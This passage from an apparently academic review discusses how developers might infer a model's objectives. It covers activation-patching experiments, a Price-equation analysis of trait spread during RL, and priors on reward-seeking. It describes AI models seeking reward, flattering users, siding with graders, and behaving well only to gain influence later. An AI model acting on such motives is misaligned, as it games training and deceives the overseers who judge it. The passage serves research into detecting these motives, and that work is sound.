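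Their own attempt was less successful. They ran GPT-OSS-20B on a second grid, with the agent or the goal in a different place, and copied activations from that run into the original one. Copying a single layer at the positions from which the map had been decoded did not change the model's choices. The choices changed only when they copied every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or at the last position before the move. The first is nearly the same as showing the model a different grid, and the second is nearly the same as replacing its answer, so neither result shows that the decoded map causes the model's moves. Arghal and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and leave the causal question open.

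Even a successful intervention would need some interpretation. Suppose strengthening a feature makes a model flatter its users more. The feature might represent a wish to please them, or only a flattering style of writing. To help distinguish these, a developer could strengthen the feature and tell the model that the user wants harsh criticism. If the feature represents a wish to please, the model should become harsher, whereas a flattering style would probably persist. Internal access makes this a better test than watching an unaltered model, but the developer still has to work out in advance what behaviour to expect under each interpretation.

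### Training history as a prior

When two objectives predict the same behaviour, observing that behaviour doesn't change the odds an observer's prior gave them. A theory of what training tends to produce could supply that prior. If the theory implied that a certain kind of training is nine times as likely to produce a reward-seeking model as one that does what its developers want, a developer whose tests couldn't distinguish the two should put the chance of reward-seeking at 90%. An error in the theory would carry over to this figure, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't correct it.

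*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* gives an exact account of how traits spread during reinforcement learning. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give each of a model's answers a score s for some trait, and write ω for the factor by which one training step multiplies the answer's probability. The average level of the trait, T, then changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs],

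where Cov is the covariance and Δs is any change in the score of the same answer. Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how traits spread under natural selection. For a trait that anyone can judge from the text alone, Δs is zero and only the covariance matters.

Suppose half of a model's answers to arithmetic questions follow a hint from the user, so that s is 1 for those answers and 0 for the others. The hints are usually right, so a training step that rewards only correct answers makes answers that follow the hint 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50% to 55%, although the reward is calculated without using the hints.

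Soubki and colleagues tested the equation in a similar setting, on a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They trained it on arithmetic questions with hints of varying accuracy, and measured how strongly wrong hints influenced its answers. The equation closely matched the measured changes over 100 training steps. But calculating ω required scoring the same answers with the model before and after each step, so the equation accounts for a change that has already happened. It also can't distinguish between two objectives that lead to exactly the same answers, because it uses only answers and their probabilities.

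The equation also applies to internal features, but for them Δs need not be zero. Training may move a concept to a different direction in the network's activations, so the same measurement can mean something different in a later version of the network. Soubki and colleagues avoided this by freezing the layers up to the one they measured. A developer who tracks a feature through ordinary training can't assume that its meaning stays the same.

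A prior over objectives requires a theory that predicts which traits will spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Arguments about these pressures have so far been mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to let researchers compare and test them. The blog post *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and such measurements could help test this.

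To see why this might happen, suppose developers run 1,000 training steps. If they use them all on one game, a trick that works only in that game can be reinforced 1,000 times. If they spread the steps evenly over 100 games, each game's own trick can be reinforced only ten times, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards can still be reinforced 1,000 times. In the post's toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. A comment on *Physics of RL* points out that this depends on whether what a model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

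Such a result would justify more suspicion of a model trained on thousands of different tasks than of one trained on a single game. It would be less useful for distinguishing between motives that all generalise well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several of these, including pursuing the reward for a whole training episode and pursuing the credit that the training algorithm assigns to a single action. It argues that reward-seekers have no special advantage over models with the other motives.

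The outcome also depends on which motives a network is likely to form. Some people argue that models which behave well only to gain influence later must be likely, because so many goals would give a model a reason to do so. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* objects that counting goals proves nothing without an account of what neural networks tend to learn. The number of possible goals matters little if training almost never produces any of them. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacked the same kind of information, because it had no prior over planners.

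Experiments could supply some of these odds. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and observed their behaviour in over 250 unfamiliar environments. With enough cases like these, a developer could estimate how often a given kind of training produces a given objective, much as Shah and colleagues learned a planner from agents with known rewards. The estimate would be reliable only for systems that resemble those in the experiments.

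The few results so far for language models conflict. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided more with its grader as reinforcement learning went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated their test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models may have been trained differently, or Olmo 3 may have absorbed the invented documents less well. Until someone separates these explanations, knowing that a model has been through reinforcement learning is little help in judging how likely it is to seek reward.
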